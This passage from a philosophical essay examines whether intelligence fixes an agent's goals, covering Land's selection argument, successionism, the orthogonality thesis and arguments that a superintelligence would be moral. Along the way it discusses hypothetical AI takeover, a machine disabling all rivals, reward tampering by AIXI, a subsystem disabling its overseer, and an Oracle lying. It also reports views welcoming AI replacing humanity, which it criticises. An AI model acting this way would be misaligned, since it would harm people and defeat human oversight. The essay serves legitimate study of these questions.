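which means that p must be greater than 0.85. He has to estimate how the pill works, and his general trust in intelligence does not give him the number.

Land could object that this calculation assumes Gandhi's present values, which a cleverer Gandhi might correct. Whether the change would be a correction depends on why his values changed. If he gave up non-violence because he had found a good argument against it, he might welcome that change even now. If the pill damaged his capacity for sympathy as a side effect, the change would be no more of a correction than one caused by a blow to the head. In either case, an observer would see a brilliant man who no longer minds killing. In describing the pill, Land does not say which kind of change to expect, so taking it means trusting an unknown process as well as intelligence.

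Gandhi also has more than two options. He could look for another way of becoming cleverer that is less likely to disturb his values. He could take a tenth of the dose and see what happens, or ask friends to lock him up if he starts buying weapons. He could first try to work out what would make a change in values an improvement. All of these require thought, so a follower of Land could count them as following the will-to-think, but then following it no longer requires Gandhi to take the pill.

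### Whether the most intelligent agents would win

When some people decide to think and others decide not to, Land says, the question is "Who's going to win?" He believes that selection has no limits that matter to us, and that it made everything we value by killing whatever failed. His argument from competition can be put like this:

1. Agents compete for the things they need to survive and grow.
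2. Intelligence helps in every kind of competition.
3. An agent that puts everything into improving its own intelligence will become more intelligent than one that also serves some fixed goal.
4. So agents of the first kind will eventually replace the others.
5. So intelligence will prevail over other values, and it is pointless to rank anything above it.

A fixed goal puts an agent at a greater disadvantage the longer the competition lasts. Suppose an agent devoted entirely to its own intelligence becomes 10% more capable each year, while a rival that also makes paperclips improves by 9.9%. After a century the paperclip maker is still 91% as capable as the other agent. After a thousand years it is about 40% as capable, and after ten thousand its capability is negligible by comparison. It falls that far behind only if growth continues at these rates and nobody wins or stops the competition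 first. A patient paperclip maker could avoid the disadvantage altogether by putting everything into intelligence until it had no rivals left, and only then making paperclips.

Agents can also restrain competition. Land admires capitalism, but firms compete under laws that forbid them from killing each other's staff. Taylor points out that economists normally assume some rule of law, while evolutionary theory does not. She also uses one of Land's political ideas to argue against him. He wants governments to compete and learn as businesses do, with dissatisfied people free to leave. She argues that if one government could predict what competition would have taught it, people would gain little by leaving. It might then become a singleton, a single authority with no serious rivals, and selection would no longer determine what it valued. Such a government might be dreadful, but its existence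 would show that competition can end.

The last step is the weakest, because agents can prevail without being worth more, as weeds do in an untended garden. If Land replies that he is only predicting what will survive, his argument gives us no reason to want that outcome.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a more careful version of the prediction. Its author accepts that intelligence does not guarantee human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but doubts that an AI able to reflect on and improve itself would keep pursuing a trivial goal it happened to acquire in training. The essay's main claim is that among agents that compete and improve themselves in rich environments, those whose goals lead them to expand their intelligence have a systematic advantage.

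The essay argues that an AI with a crude goal, such as making paperclips, might lose a ruthless competition to rivals without such a goal. A paperclip is a rough human category, so as the AI's understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip in its new terms. It would also have to go on caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of training. The essay also compares intelligence with adaptations such as claws, which help an animal in one way of life, while intelligence helps it adapt to many.

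These disadvantages are probably small. A machine that could rebuild a solar system should have little trouble recognising a paperclip. "Intelligence" is also a rough human category, and an agent maximising it would have to keep deciding what counted as intelligence as its picture of the world changed. It might find this harder, since people agree much more readily about what counts as a paperclip.

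The essay cites human beings as evidence that goals grow along with intelligence. An urge to explore the next valley has become an effort to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the pursuit of status has produced abstract mathematics. This is good evidence that intelligence can transform a simple drive, but weaker evidence that drives converge on intelligence. Human goals seem to have multiplied, since the physicists who map that radiation also fall in love, follow football teams and worry about their children.

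One commenter on the essay gives the example of ants, which are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings so well. The commenter suggests that huge numbers of simple programs could outcompete very intelligent ones if they copied themselves quickly, using few resources, and took useful mechanisms from each other. The essay's author replies that ants are not competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This may be true of ants, which evolve slowly, but the reply does not address the commenter's programs, which would evolve quickly.

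The author calls the possibility of an early victory "the real crux". A machine with a stupid goal may need to win only once, because with a decisive lead it could disable every possible rival and then do as it liked. The author replies that keeping control forever would itself require intelligence, because the machine would have to repair itself, supervise its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully foresee. But this gives the machine a reason to stay intelligent, and it could do so purely to protect its paperclips.

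The essay lists evidence that would count against the view, including AI systems that keep their literal training targets as they become much more capable, agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents devoted to intelligence, and a singleton that locks in a trivial goal before selection can act. The essay therefore makes a prediction that evidence could refute, which Land's argument about reason does not.

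The essay does not show that the outcome would be good, and its author doesn't expect humans and superintelligent machines to coexist peacefully. It ends with doubt that a real superintelligence would "spend the stars on paperclips when they could buy higher capacity for spending stars". But capacity is for doing something with, and an agent that always acquired more of it would never do anything else. It is hard to see why that would be a better use of the stars than making paperclips.

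### Welcoming a successor

The same essay suggests that if value means richer understanding, agency and beauty, the human brain may not be the only thing that can produce it. Some people go further and think it would be acceptable, or even good, for more intelligent AI to replace humanity. This view is called successionism, and its supporters do not all value the same thing.

The roboticist Hans Moravec thinks of future machines as our descendants. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicts that they will work for us at first, then seek their own fortunes while we fade away like aged parents. He thinks little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even the detailed workings of individual minds. In *Robot* (1999), he says we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute, though he hopes we can first arrange a comfortable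 retirement. Moravec values the machines for their intelligence, but also because they come from us and carry on our culture.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, comes closer to valuing intelligence itself. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he argues we should prepare for AI succession and embrace it, and asks why we would want to keep greater beings subservient. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking succession is inevitable: no single authority runs the world on behalf of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

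The last of these reasons repeats the argument from competition, and the first assumes that humans will not organise themselves well enough to restrain that competition. Even if Sutton is right about both, something inevitable is not necessarily good, and we can prepare for it without welcoming it, as we can with death. He needs a separate reason to welcome succession, and his is that humanity should be proud of bringing about a great transition from things that merely copy themselves to things that minds design. He also says he would prefer change to be voluntary.

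Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, sets a higher standard in his essay *A Worthy Successor*. He describes an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. He says it would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. A highly intelligent machine that felt nothing would fail his test, and so would a conscious one that only ever made paperclips. He has called for international coordination because he fears that companies racing each other will build something unworthy.

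Of these writers, only Land clearly puts intelligence itself first. Suppose a machine far surpassed us at everything, felt nothing and had erased all record of humanity. Land would have no reason to object, given his own arguments. Moravec would see humanity's family line as lost, and Faggella would consider the outcome a disaster. Someone can therefore support a successor to humanity and still deny that intelligence is the highest value.

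Critics object that successionism discounts the people who are already alive. Taylor's review shows how easily this can happen. She says that a machine with humane values and a paperclip maker would agree about most of what should happen over the next million years or so, including converting most of the Earth into computers and replacing biology with simulations or tiny machines. They would disagree about whether to build a roughly human utopia or giant paperclip structures in the end, which she calls a dispute over "luxury consumerism". But the conversion itself would matter a great deal to people who live on the Earth and want to stay.

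Moravec's comparison with children doesn't remove the difficulty, because parents expect their children to outlive them but not to force them out. People who chose to have fewer children and leave the world to machines they admired would wrong far fewer people than machines that killed humans to replace them. Even if the machines were worth more than humans, that would not justify the killing. A great mathematician may not take a less gifted neighbour's kidneys, even if she needs them and her work is worth more than his.

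Successionists sometimes reply that their critics are biased towards their own species. Max Tegmark reports in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon. The word comes from the debate about animals. Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he argued that an animal's pain matters as much as similar human pain.

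The charge is fair against someone who says that a conscious machine could never matter because it is not human, but not against someone who objects equally to killing people and killing conscious machines. Singer's argument is also a problem for anyone who puts intelligence first, because he thinks that suffering counts equally whoever suffers, however intelligent they are. If it is wrong for us to dismiss a pig's pain because the pig is less intelligent, it is also wrong for a superintelligence to dismiss ours for that reason.

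Other critics accept that they are biased towards humans and defend the bias. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thinks we should then ask whose side we are on, rather than try to decide from some neutral standpoint whether the aliens are right. Such loyalty explains why people might resist even a worthy successor. But people have asked the same question in defence of racism, so loyalty needs limits. The case against killing existing people is stronger if it rests instead on their wish to go on living, which the arrival of a cleverer being would not change.

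## The orthogonality thesis: whether intelligence fixes an agent's goals

Faggella wants a successor that keeps developing new kinds of value, and Land expects the most intelligent minds to pursue intelligence itself. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence alone guarantees neither goal. Bostrom, who named the thesis in 2012, pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph and claims that an agent could exist at more or less every point on it.

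His main reason is that searching for a good plan is the same sort of task whatever the plan is for. A satnav will find the fastest route to a hospital for a surgeon or for someone who means to blow it up, and a better satnav would help both.

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to Bostrom's 2003 paper. It is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual story, it becomes superintelligent and turns the whole world into paperclips, including people, because it can use their matter and not because it is hostile to them. The trivial goal makes the example useful, since readers are unlikely to think that paperclips have a deep worth that a great mind would recognise.

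The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't have complicated motives, because it wouldn't have enough memory for them. A mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build. He doesn't think the thesis makes a superintelligence unpredictable, either. If competent engineers gave a machine a stable goal, we could expect it to pursue that goal. A machine copied from a person's brain might inherit that person's motives.

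### Hume on reason and desire

The idea goes back to Hume, who wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason is the slave of the passions. You can work out by reason that a glass contains poison, but whether you put it down depends on whether you want to live. Hume thought that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger would not be making an error of reason. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) applies this to machines and concludes that an advanced AI would use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than decide they were pointless.

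Many philosophers disagree with Hume and think that a moral belief can motivate a person by itself. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true. A strong enough desire could override that motivation, as when a gambler sees that he should go home, feels some pull to leave, and stays at the table. A machine might also be extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that motivate. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire, although it still steers the world towards some outcome. The first case is the most convincing because people often act this way. The other two depend on how much a mind could understand while missing moral truths, if there are any.

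### Possible, no harder, likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims.

- Possibility: a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
- Equal difficulty: a highly intelligent agent with an odd goal is no harder to build than one with any other goal.
- Likelihood: people are likely to build highly intelligent agents whose goals are bad for humans.

Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* discusses an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that odd goals pose no extra difficulty. If aliens reliably paid us a fortune for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem, so it would need no special kind of intelligence. This is a good argument about pursuing an odd goal, but it shows less about building a machine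 that has one. The aliens can motivate us just by making an offer, but an engineer has to get the goal into the machine.

*Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post, objects that a system able to serve every goal equally well would be far too inefficient. Specialised systems can store solutions to recurring problems, while a fully general one has to work out more from scratch. A taxi driver who has memorised one city gets around it faster than a stranger with a map, but much of that knowledge is useless in another city. If AI systems are like this, changing a finished machine's goal could make it less skilled, so it would be misleading to think of a goal as a part that engineers can swap. A machine whose goal had been paperclips from the start would not be handicapped, because its stored solutions would be about paperclips.

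Such machines could be possible, and no harder to build than others, without being likely. Bakers could make a wedding cake with salt as easily as with sugar, but they hardly ever do. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI defend the claim that such machines are possible and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely, or even certain. This criticism is fair whenever someone argues that a new AI will probably have a terrible goal because most possible goals are terrible. That would follow only if engineers picked goals at random.

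Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, agrees that engineers will aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to them that high intelligence won't produce good goals by itself. Engineers can give a machine a goal they didn't intend, and Armstrong points out that they could also give it exactly the goal they intended and realise only later that it was the wrong one. How often such mistakes would happen depends on how training shapes goals, which can't be deduced from the orthogonality thesis. Experiments in which retraining changes a model's values are relevant evidence.

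### From ideal agents to machines we could build

Armstrong gives the most detailed argument for the thesis. He concedes that it is false if taken literally, since an agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay efficient for long. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, for example because it would need twenty years each time it checked what it wanted.

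He starts with AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised. In the notation of Legg and Hutter's measure, AIXI is the policy with the highest possible universal intelligence:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though a large gap remains between the theory and today's AI. The formula does not specify what earns the reward. Whether a device rewarded AIXI for each paperclip or for curing the sick, AIXI would use the same formula to work out how to collect the rewards.

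However, AIXI pursues the reward, so it might learn to tamper with the device instead of making paperclips. Armstrong's other ideal agent avoids this problem. He imagines a computer outside the universe, powerful enough to predict the results of any action, and an agent inside the universe that follows its advice. The agent can ask the computer which action would lead to the most paperclips and then take that action.

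Nobody could build either of these, so Armstrong next asks whether an efficient agent with any given goal could actually exist. If a being like AIXI wanted paperclips and set out to design a machine that could work in our universe, it would design the best paperclip maker that physics allows. Anyone who says that no efficient agent could have this goal must say that the designer would fail, that a human society would fail to design one even with a million years and vast resources, and that no training or evolution could produce one. They must also deny that a rich society could achieve the goal itself if it badly wanted to, since a society can also act as an agent.

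The example of the brilliant designer is weaker than it seems. It makes denying the orthogonality thesis look implausible but doesn't disprove the denial, because the designer would fail if no efficient paperclip maker could exist. The argument about societies is better because it has real examples. The ancient Egyptians organised thousands of people to build limestone pyramids for their dead kings, and the strangeness of the project did not make their engineering worse.

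Armstrong then considers AI about as capable as a person. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and an AI that copied a human mind could have any of them. He widens the range by arguing that an AI could pursue as an end what people do only as a means. A person with a gun to their head will fill in forms or walk dogs with great care, and the threat does not make them any less intelligent. Engineers could combine the gunman and the victim in one machine. A simple part would check progress towards some goal and punish a cleverer part whose own goal was to survive, so the machine as a whole would pursue the first goal. But the cleverer part would have a reason to disable the simple one, so this design would probably become less reliable as the machine became more intelligent.

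Armstrong considers the view that every superintelligent AI we could build would end up with one of a few goals. A builder who wanted paperclips would have good reason to stop the machine from drifting towards another goal. If this view were right, almost every such attempt would have to fail, even when the builder knew about the danger. Engineers often fail, but Armstrong asks why their failed attempts should all lead to the same few goals rather than to a wider range.

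He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A less intelligent AI that wanted paperclips could ask the Oracle about each of its options and choose the best. Together they would make a superintelligent paperclip maker. If intelligence ruled out bad goals, Oracles would have to be impossible. The argument works only if the Oracle answers honestly no matter who asks. An Oracle with its own goals might lie to the paperclip maker, but it is hard to see why every possible Oracle would.

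Armstrong argues that in machines people could build, high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little. This is weaker than the orthogonality thesis, which he does not claim to have proved for such machines. His arguments support the weaker claim well if "intelligence" means efficiency at reaching goals, as he says it does.

### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual case for AI risk depends on an ambiguity in that word. They set out the case like this:

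1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first, superintelligence is a greater form of human general intelligence, which people can use to question their own goals. The second holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

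Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while the general must keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Omohundro's chess robot would have to think like the general, since it considers banks and power supplies as well as the board. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that its reasoning would stop there. They imagine a future Go program that can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently can't work out that some things are more important than Go.

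Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider both thoughts, but considering a claim is different from accepting it. A more intelligent person, for example, can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese but is less likely to accept it. If "more important" means "leading to more wins at Go", the program will correctly conclude that nothing is more important than Go. If it means "preventing more suffering", the program may agree that many things are more important and still not care.

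Häggström similarly considers a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to, because that is its only standard. Since changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, it would keep the goal it had. It might change its goal if doing so meant more paperclips, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find, but offered to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> of them if the maximiser took up ecosystems instead.

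Müller and Cannon's example of the general supports Häggström's position more than their own. The general gives up the battle to win the war, so she is still finding means to an end. For the example to show that intelligence does more than this, she would have to question whether the war was worth winning.

Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes question their deepest goals and change them, but people have many goals and can judge one by another. A banker who gives up her career after thinking about her children already cared about them. A machine with only one final goal would have nothing else to judge it by, so Häggström's reply works for the paperclip maximiser. A machine with a jumble of half-formed goals might revise them much as people do, and could become either kinder or more ruthless.

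Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable goal like making paperclips. That would be false if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. He doubts this, but mentions an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Armstrong, that an AI's goals might drift as it improved and eventually settle at one of a limited number of end points. Engineers would then have to give it initial goals that would drift somewhere acceptable.

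### Values that shift as understanding grows

Taylor defends a view close to this in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She thinks becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without determining them completely, and she does not expect all intelligent agents to end up with the same values.

One of her arguments concerns consistency. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap a drink for one they prefer. A trader can keep selling them swaps until they run out of money. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice this and fix its preferences, so some sets of values fit high intelligence better than others. This is a good point, but consistency constrains only how an agent's preferences fit together, and an agent that always prefers more paperclips to fewer is consistent.

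Values also depend on an agent's picture of the world. A child who wants above all to please Father Christmas needs a new goal once she learns that he doesn't exist. She might decide to please her parents, try to be good for its own sake, or enjoy the presents. Her new knowledge rules out the old goal but doesn't determine which of these she should adopt. Taylor thinks superintelligence would bring many such changes, and she is not convinced that anyone can find a satisfactory way to translate old values into a new picture of the world.

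Her most technical argument is that beliefs and values can be impossible to tell apart from outside. Let P(w) be the probability that an agent gives to a state of the world w, and let U be the value it puts on an outcome. Now take a second agent that gives twice as much weight to every state in which it rains, but puts only half as much value on anything that happens there:

$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\,(1+[e(w)]), \qquad U' = \frac{U}{1+[e(w)]}$$

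Here [e(w)] is 1 if it rains in w and 0 otherwise. When the second agent multiplies probability by value, the doubling and the halving cancel, so the two agents always make the same choices.

For example, suppose the first agent thinks the chance of rain is 1/2. Taking an umbrella is worth 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise, while leaving it at home is worth 3 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 2 and leaving it has 1.5, so the agent takes it. The second agent thinks the chance of rain is 2/3 but values an umbrella in the rain at only 2. Its expected values are 4/3 for taking the umbrella and 1 for leaving it, so it also takes the umbrella.

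Taylor argues that intelligence probably affects values, because it clearly affects beliefs and nobody can tell an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour. She considers this weaker than her argument from consistency. An engineer might build a machine that stored its probabilities and its values in separate files, and anyone who opened the files could tell which was which. But human brains don't seem to have such files, so it may be unclear which human values engineers should give a machine.

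Taylor's preferred model of a reasoner with limited time is logical induction, in which computer programs bet on mathematical statements as a theorem prover works through them. The resulting probabilities become more consistent with each other over time, but for statements that nobody could ever prove or disprove, they can settle at different numbers. Taylor thinks an agent's values could behave like this too, changing as it thinks without having to reach one particular answer. The model shows that this pattern is coherent, but not that the values of real AI systems will follow it.

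One reader of the essay replied that the possibility claim survives these arguments, and Taylor says in the discussion that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. Her arguments instead threaten the claim of equal difficulty. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, where 0 would mean that they move together completely, but admits that it is unclear what question she is answering. The same reader guesses 60 degrees. Nobody has found a way to measure this angle, so neither guess is strong evidence.

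Obliqueness would not make a superintelligence safe either, since kind values could also shift as intelligence grows. Taylor says obliqueness does not imply that such a machine would be morally good, and she thinks it is impossible to give a superintelligence the values humans have now.

### Bodies and goals

Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, claims to refute the thesis by considering what intelligence needs in order to act. He too begins with AIXI, which, like Legg and Hutter's measure, depends on the choice of an idealised computer. That choice can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly. Bennett regards this computer as a kind of body, because it interprets everything AIXI does. He then argues that every body favours some goals over others, as a fish's body favours swimming over climbing. Since intelligence depends on having a body, he concludes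 that intelligence and goals are not independent.

Bennett (2023) had already named the mistake he sees here "computational dualism", after Descartes, who treated mind and body as separate things that interact. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, because AIXI treats itself as acting on its environment from outside.

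Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, writes success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns software into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment that determines whether the behaviour succeeds. A program that steers a robot perfectly will drive it into a wall if someone swaps the wires to its wheels. Bennett therefore considers it pointless to make claims about success from the software alone.

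This is a serious objection to calling a piece of software intelligent in isolation, and it weakens AIXI as a neutral standard. But the orthogonality thesis can be about whole machines, including their hardware. Bennett's argument gives no reason to think that a machine with a suitable body couldn't be very good at making paperclips, and he says that every body can be optimal for the right goal. Some bodies also suit many goals. Human hands can perform surgery or make bombs, and an AI with a bank account could order medicine or steel wire.

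Bennett's definition of intelligence treats a system's purpose as what it does. If we accept this, intelligence and goals are connected by definition, but a chess program that loses every game then has losing as its purpose, and we can no longer say that it fails at its goal. His argument does show that a particular body makes some goals easier to achieve than others. This counts much more against the claim that all goals are equally difficult than against the claim that they are all possible.

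*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) raises a related objection based on research on human beings. It argues that our intelligence is closely bound up with our emotions, desires and sense of self, so the idea of a purely rational intelligence that could serve any goal is mistaken about how minds work. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* bases a similar objection on evolution. If these accounts are right, an intelligent machine may need some emotions or desires. But they would not have to be human ones, and people with a full range of human emotions have worked both to relieve famines and to cause them.

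### Intelligence as a possible final goal

If a machine could have almost any final goal, it could have the goal of increasing intelligence. That machine might give up everything else for the smallest gain in intelligence, which would make intelligence its highest value in the strict sense. It would then give everyone the drug that makes people slightly cleverer and permanently miserable. The possibility claim therefore counts against the view that no superintelligence could put intelligence first, and equally against Land's view that a sufficiently intelligent agent must do so, since the paperclip maximiser is possible too.

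Armstrong's version of the thesis does not quite establish this, because he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. But he does so to rule out agents that want to become less efficient, and an agent that wanted to become more intelligent would not undermine itself in that way. His exclusion also doesn't apply to an agent that wanted every other mind in the galaxy to be as intelligent as possible and did not count its own.

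It could be hard to tell from a machine's early behaviour whether it valued intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser would also improve its own intelligence, build computers and study physics, because these would help it make paperclips later. The two machines might differ only near the end, when the paperclip maximiser no longer needed its spare computers and melted them down for wire, while the machine that valued intelligence kept its computers running.

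A machine could value intelligence above everything else, but that is no evidence that intelligence is the highest value, just as the possibility of a paperclip maximiser is no evidence that paperclips are. Kant could accept the orthogonality thesis and still say that a good will is worth more than any amount of intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence is the highest value could accept it too, but would then have to worry that a superintelligence might care about intelligence only as a way of making paperclips.

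## Whether a superintelligence would discover moral truth and act on it

Many people hope for the exception to the orthogonality thesis that Häggström allows, moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. They need not think that intelligence is the highest value, only that a great mind would see what is valuable and respect it. Their argument has four premises:

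1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would find out which ones are true.
3. Knowing them would move the system to act on them, even against its other goals.
4. These truths protect humans.

If all four hold, a superintelligence would treat humans well whatever its makers intended. *Against Coercion* (2026) defends a version of this, arguing that if there are objective moral values and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt those values whether or not its designers want it to. The AI would then reject the values people tried to give it only where people had got them wrong.

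Moral realism, the premise that there are moral truths, requires more than wide agreement on moral questions. Cruelty would have to be wrong even for a machine that shared none of our history, just as 17 is prime for anyone who can count. The premise about discovery requires that a superintelligence could find these truths through reasoning and evidence. If only a being that has felt pain can understand what is bad about it, a machine that felt nothing might never find out. The premise about motivation requires that recognizing moral truths would give the machine a motive strong enough to outweigh whatever else it wants.

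People sometimes support the premise about discovery by citing how much humans already agree about morality. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, replies that we agree about things like health and wealth largely because they help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter would both cure malaria. With far more powerful technology, the first might put everyone into a state of bliss with hardly any preferences left, and the second might think this a disaster. The essay compares moral thinkers to walkers who set off from the same spot, who must still be close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

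The comparison assumes that the walkers have no common destination. If there are moral truths and good reasoning leads towards them, further reasoning could bring people closer to agreement, as longer study does in mathematics. The essay therefore shows that present moral agreement is weak evidence that a superintelligence would discover moral truth, but it does not refute that premise.

### Hume, Kant and Parfit on rational machines

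*What might superintelligences value?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, contrasts two traditions. On the Humean view, learning more helps a machine get what it wants but does not change what it ultimately wants. On the Kantian view, some things are worth wanting and others are not, so rational beings who learn more will come to want the same things.

If the Kantian view is right, making machines more intelligent could also make them morally better. But intelligence would have to bring rationality with it, and rationality would have to bring morality. Kant may include morality in what he means by "rational", in which case a machine could be superb at physics and strategy without being rational in his sense. The Kantian view also poses a problem for engineers, because a machine that can reason its way out of bad values might also reason its way out of the values they gave it.

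Parfit challenges Hume's view that no ultimate preference can be irrational by imagining a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man makes no factual mistake. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt as much as on any other day, and that he will be the one in pain. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Yet he would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit concludes that this preference is irrational in itself, because nothing about Tuesdays could justify it. Someone could argue that wanting paperclips more than people's lives is also irrational in itself.

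Bostrom replies that such a man could still plan superbly, and he gives a similar answer about morality. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, a machine might lack the faculty to comprehend them and still plan just as well. This is a good answer for predicting what a machine could do, since a machine that couldn't comprehend moral facts could be just as dangerous.

However, irrational ends and bad planning are harder to separate than this suggests. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) recounts an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagined the daily life of Hortense, a person like Parfit's man. To save a little money on anaesthetic, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows that she will be horrified when the day arrives and will cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there and outwit a future self who will remember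 the whole plan. Her strange preference makes her a worse planner. A paperclip maximiser would not have this problem, because its goal would stay the same from day to day.

### From coherent goals to ethical ones

Petersen uses Hortense in an argument that a superintelligence would probably be ethical. He starts from how hard it is to say what a paperclip is, rather than from moral truth. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is 20 nanometres long, or so flimsy that it would snap if anyone used it? What if nobody could ever use it, because the machine has turned all the people and paper into paperclips? Engineers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so he concludes that the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

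Petersen proposes that a machine could learn a final goal by checking how coherent its goals are with each other and with its beliefs. A goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips needs revising, and so does a goal of making them from a material that doesn't exist. His proposal responds to a problem that seems to make learning a final goal impossible. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen thinks coherence can serve as the standard because it is too formal to count as a goal itself. We do think people can learn what to want, as when Scrooge comes to care more about good cheer than about money.

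Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics:

1. A coherent agent's plans must fit with those of its future selves. Hortense's do not.
2. People can copy and alter software, so there is no sharp line between a program's future self and a descendant that carries on its goals.
3. The same is true looking backwards. The machine's designers passed their goal on to it, so it should interpret the goal in the light of what they wanted. They wanted paperclips that people could use.
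4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's either, so the machine must look for a set of goals that makes sense of them all.
5. To reason in this way about all creatures' goals is, plausibly, to reason ethically.

The weakest step is the one back to the designers. A daughter may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the family shop, understand exactly why they wanted this, and become a dentist without being incoherent. In the same way, a machine could know why people wanted paperclips without taking that as a reason to make them. Coherence also does not determine whose goals an agent should include. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen hopes that a superintelligence's beliefs about how goals pass from one agent to another would keep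 it from being like this, but Caligula could accept those beliefs and still enjoy the suffering.

Petersen himself points out another gap. If engineers specified a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, the machine would not need to learn its goal. If such a simple goal could produce a superintelligence, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, based on his own judgement of how likely it is that every step of the argument holds. The argument could succeed even if moral realism is false, because it does not need moral truths independent of everyone's wishes.

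### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung replies to two arguments that a superintelligence would be moral. The first is that moral ability comes with intelligence. He discusses Müller and Cannon's claim that general intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals, and the philosopher Peter Railton's hypothesis that people learn to respond to evidence and to moral considerations together. Railton cites research on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If Railton is right, a machine without moral sensitivity might also be worse at solving other problems.

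In a shorter summary of his paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This makes a link between intelligence and moral insight seem plausible, but it is weak evidence. Einstein and many others who left Germany were Jewish, and they didn't need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong with a government that persecuted them. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, supported Hitler.

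Dung mainly replies that the orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants. The thesis allows that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers ever and always answer correctly when someone asks what they ought to do. But if the machine wanted only paperclips, those answers would not motivate it. Dung and Häggström both argue that it would usually have no reason to change its goal.

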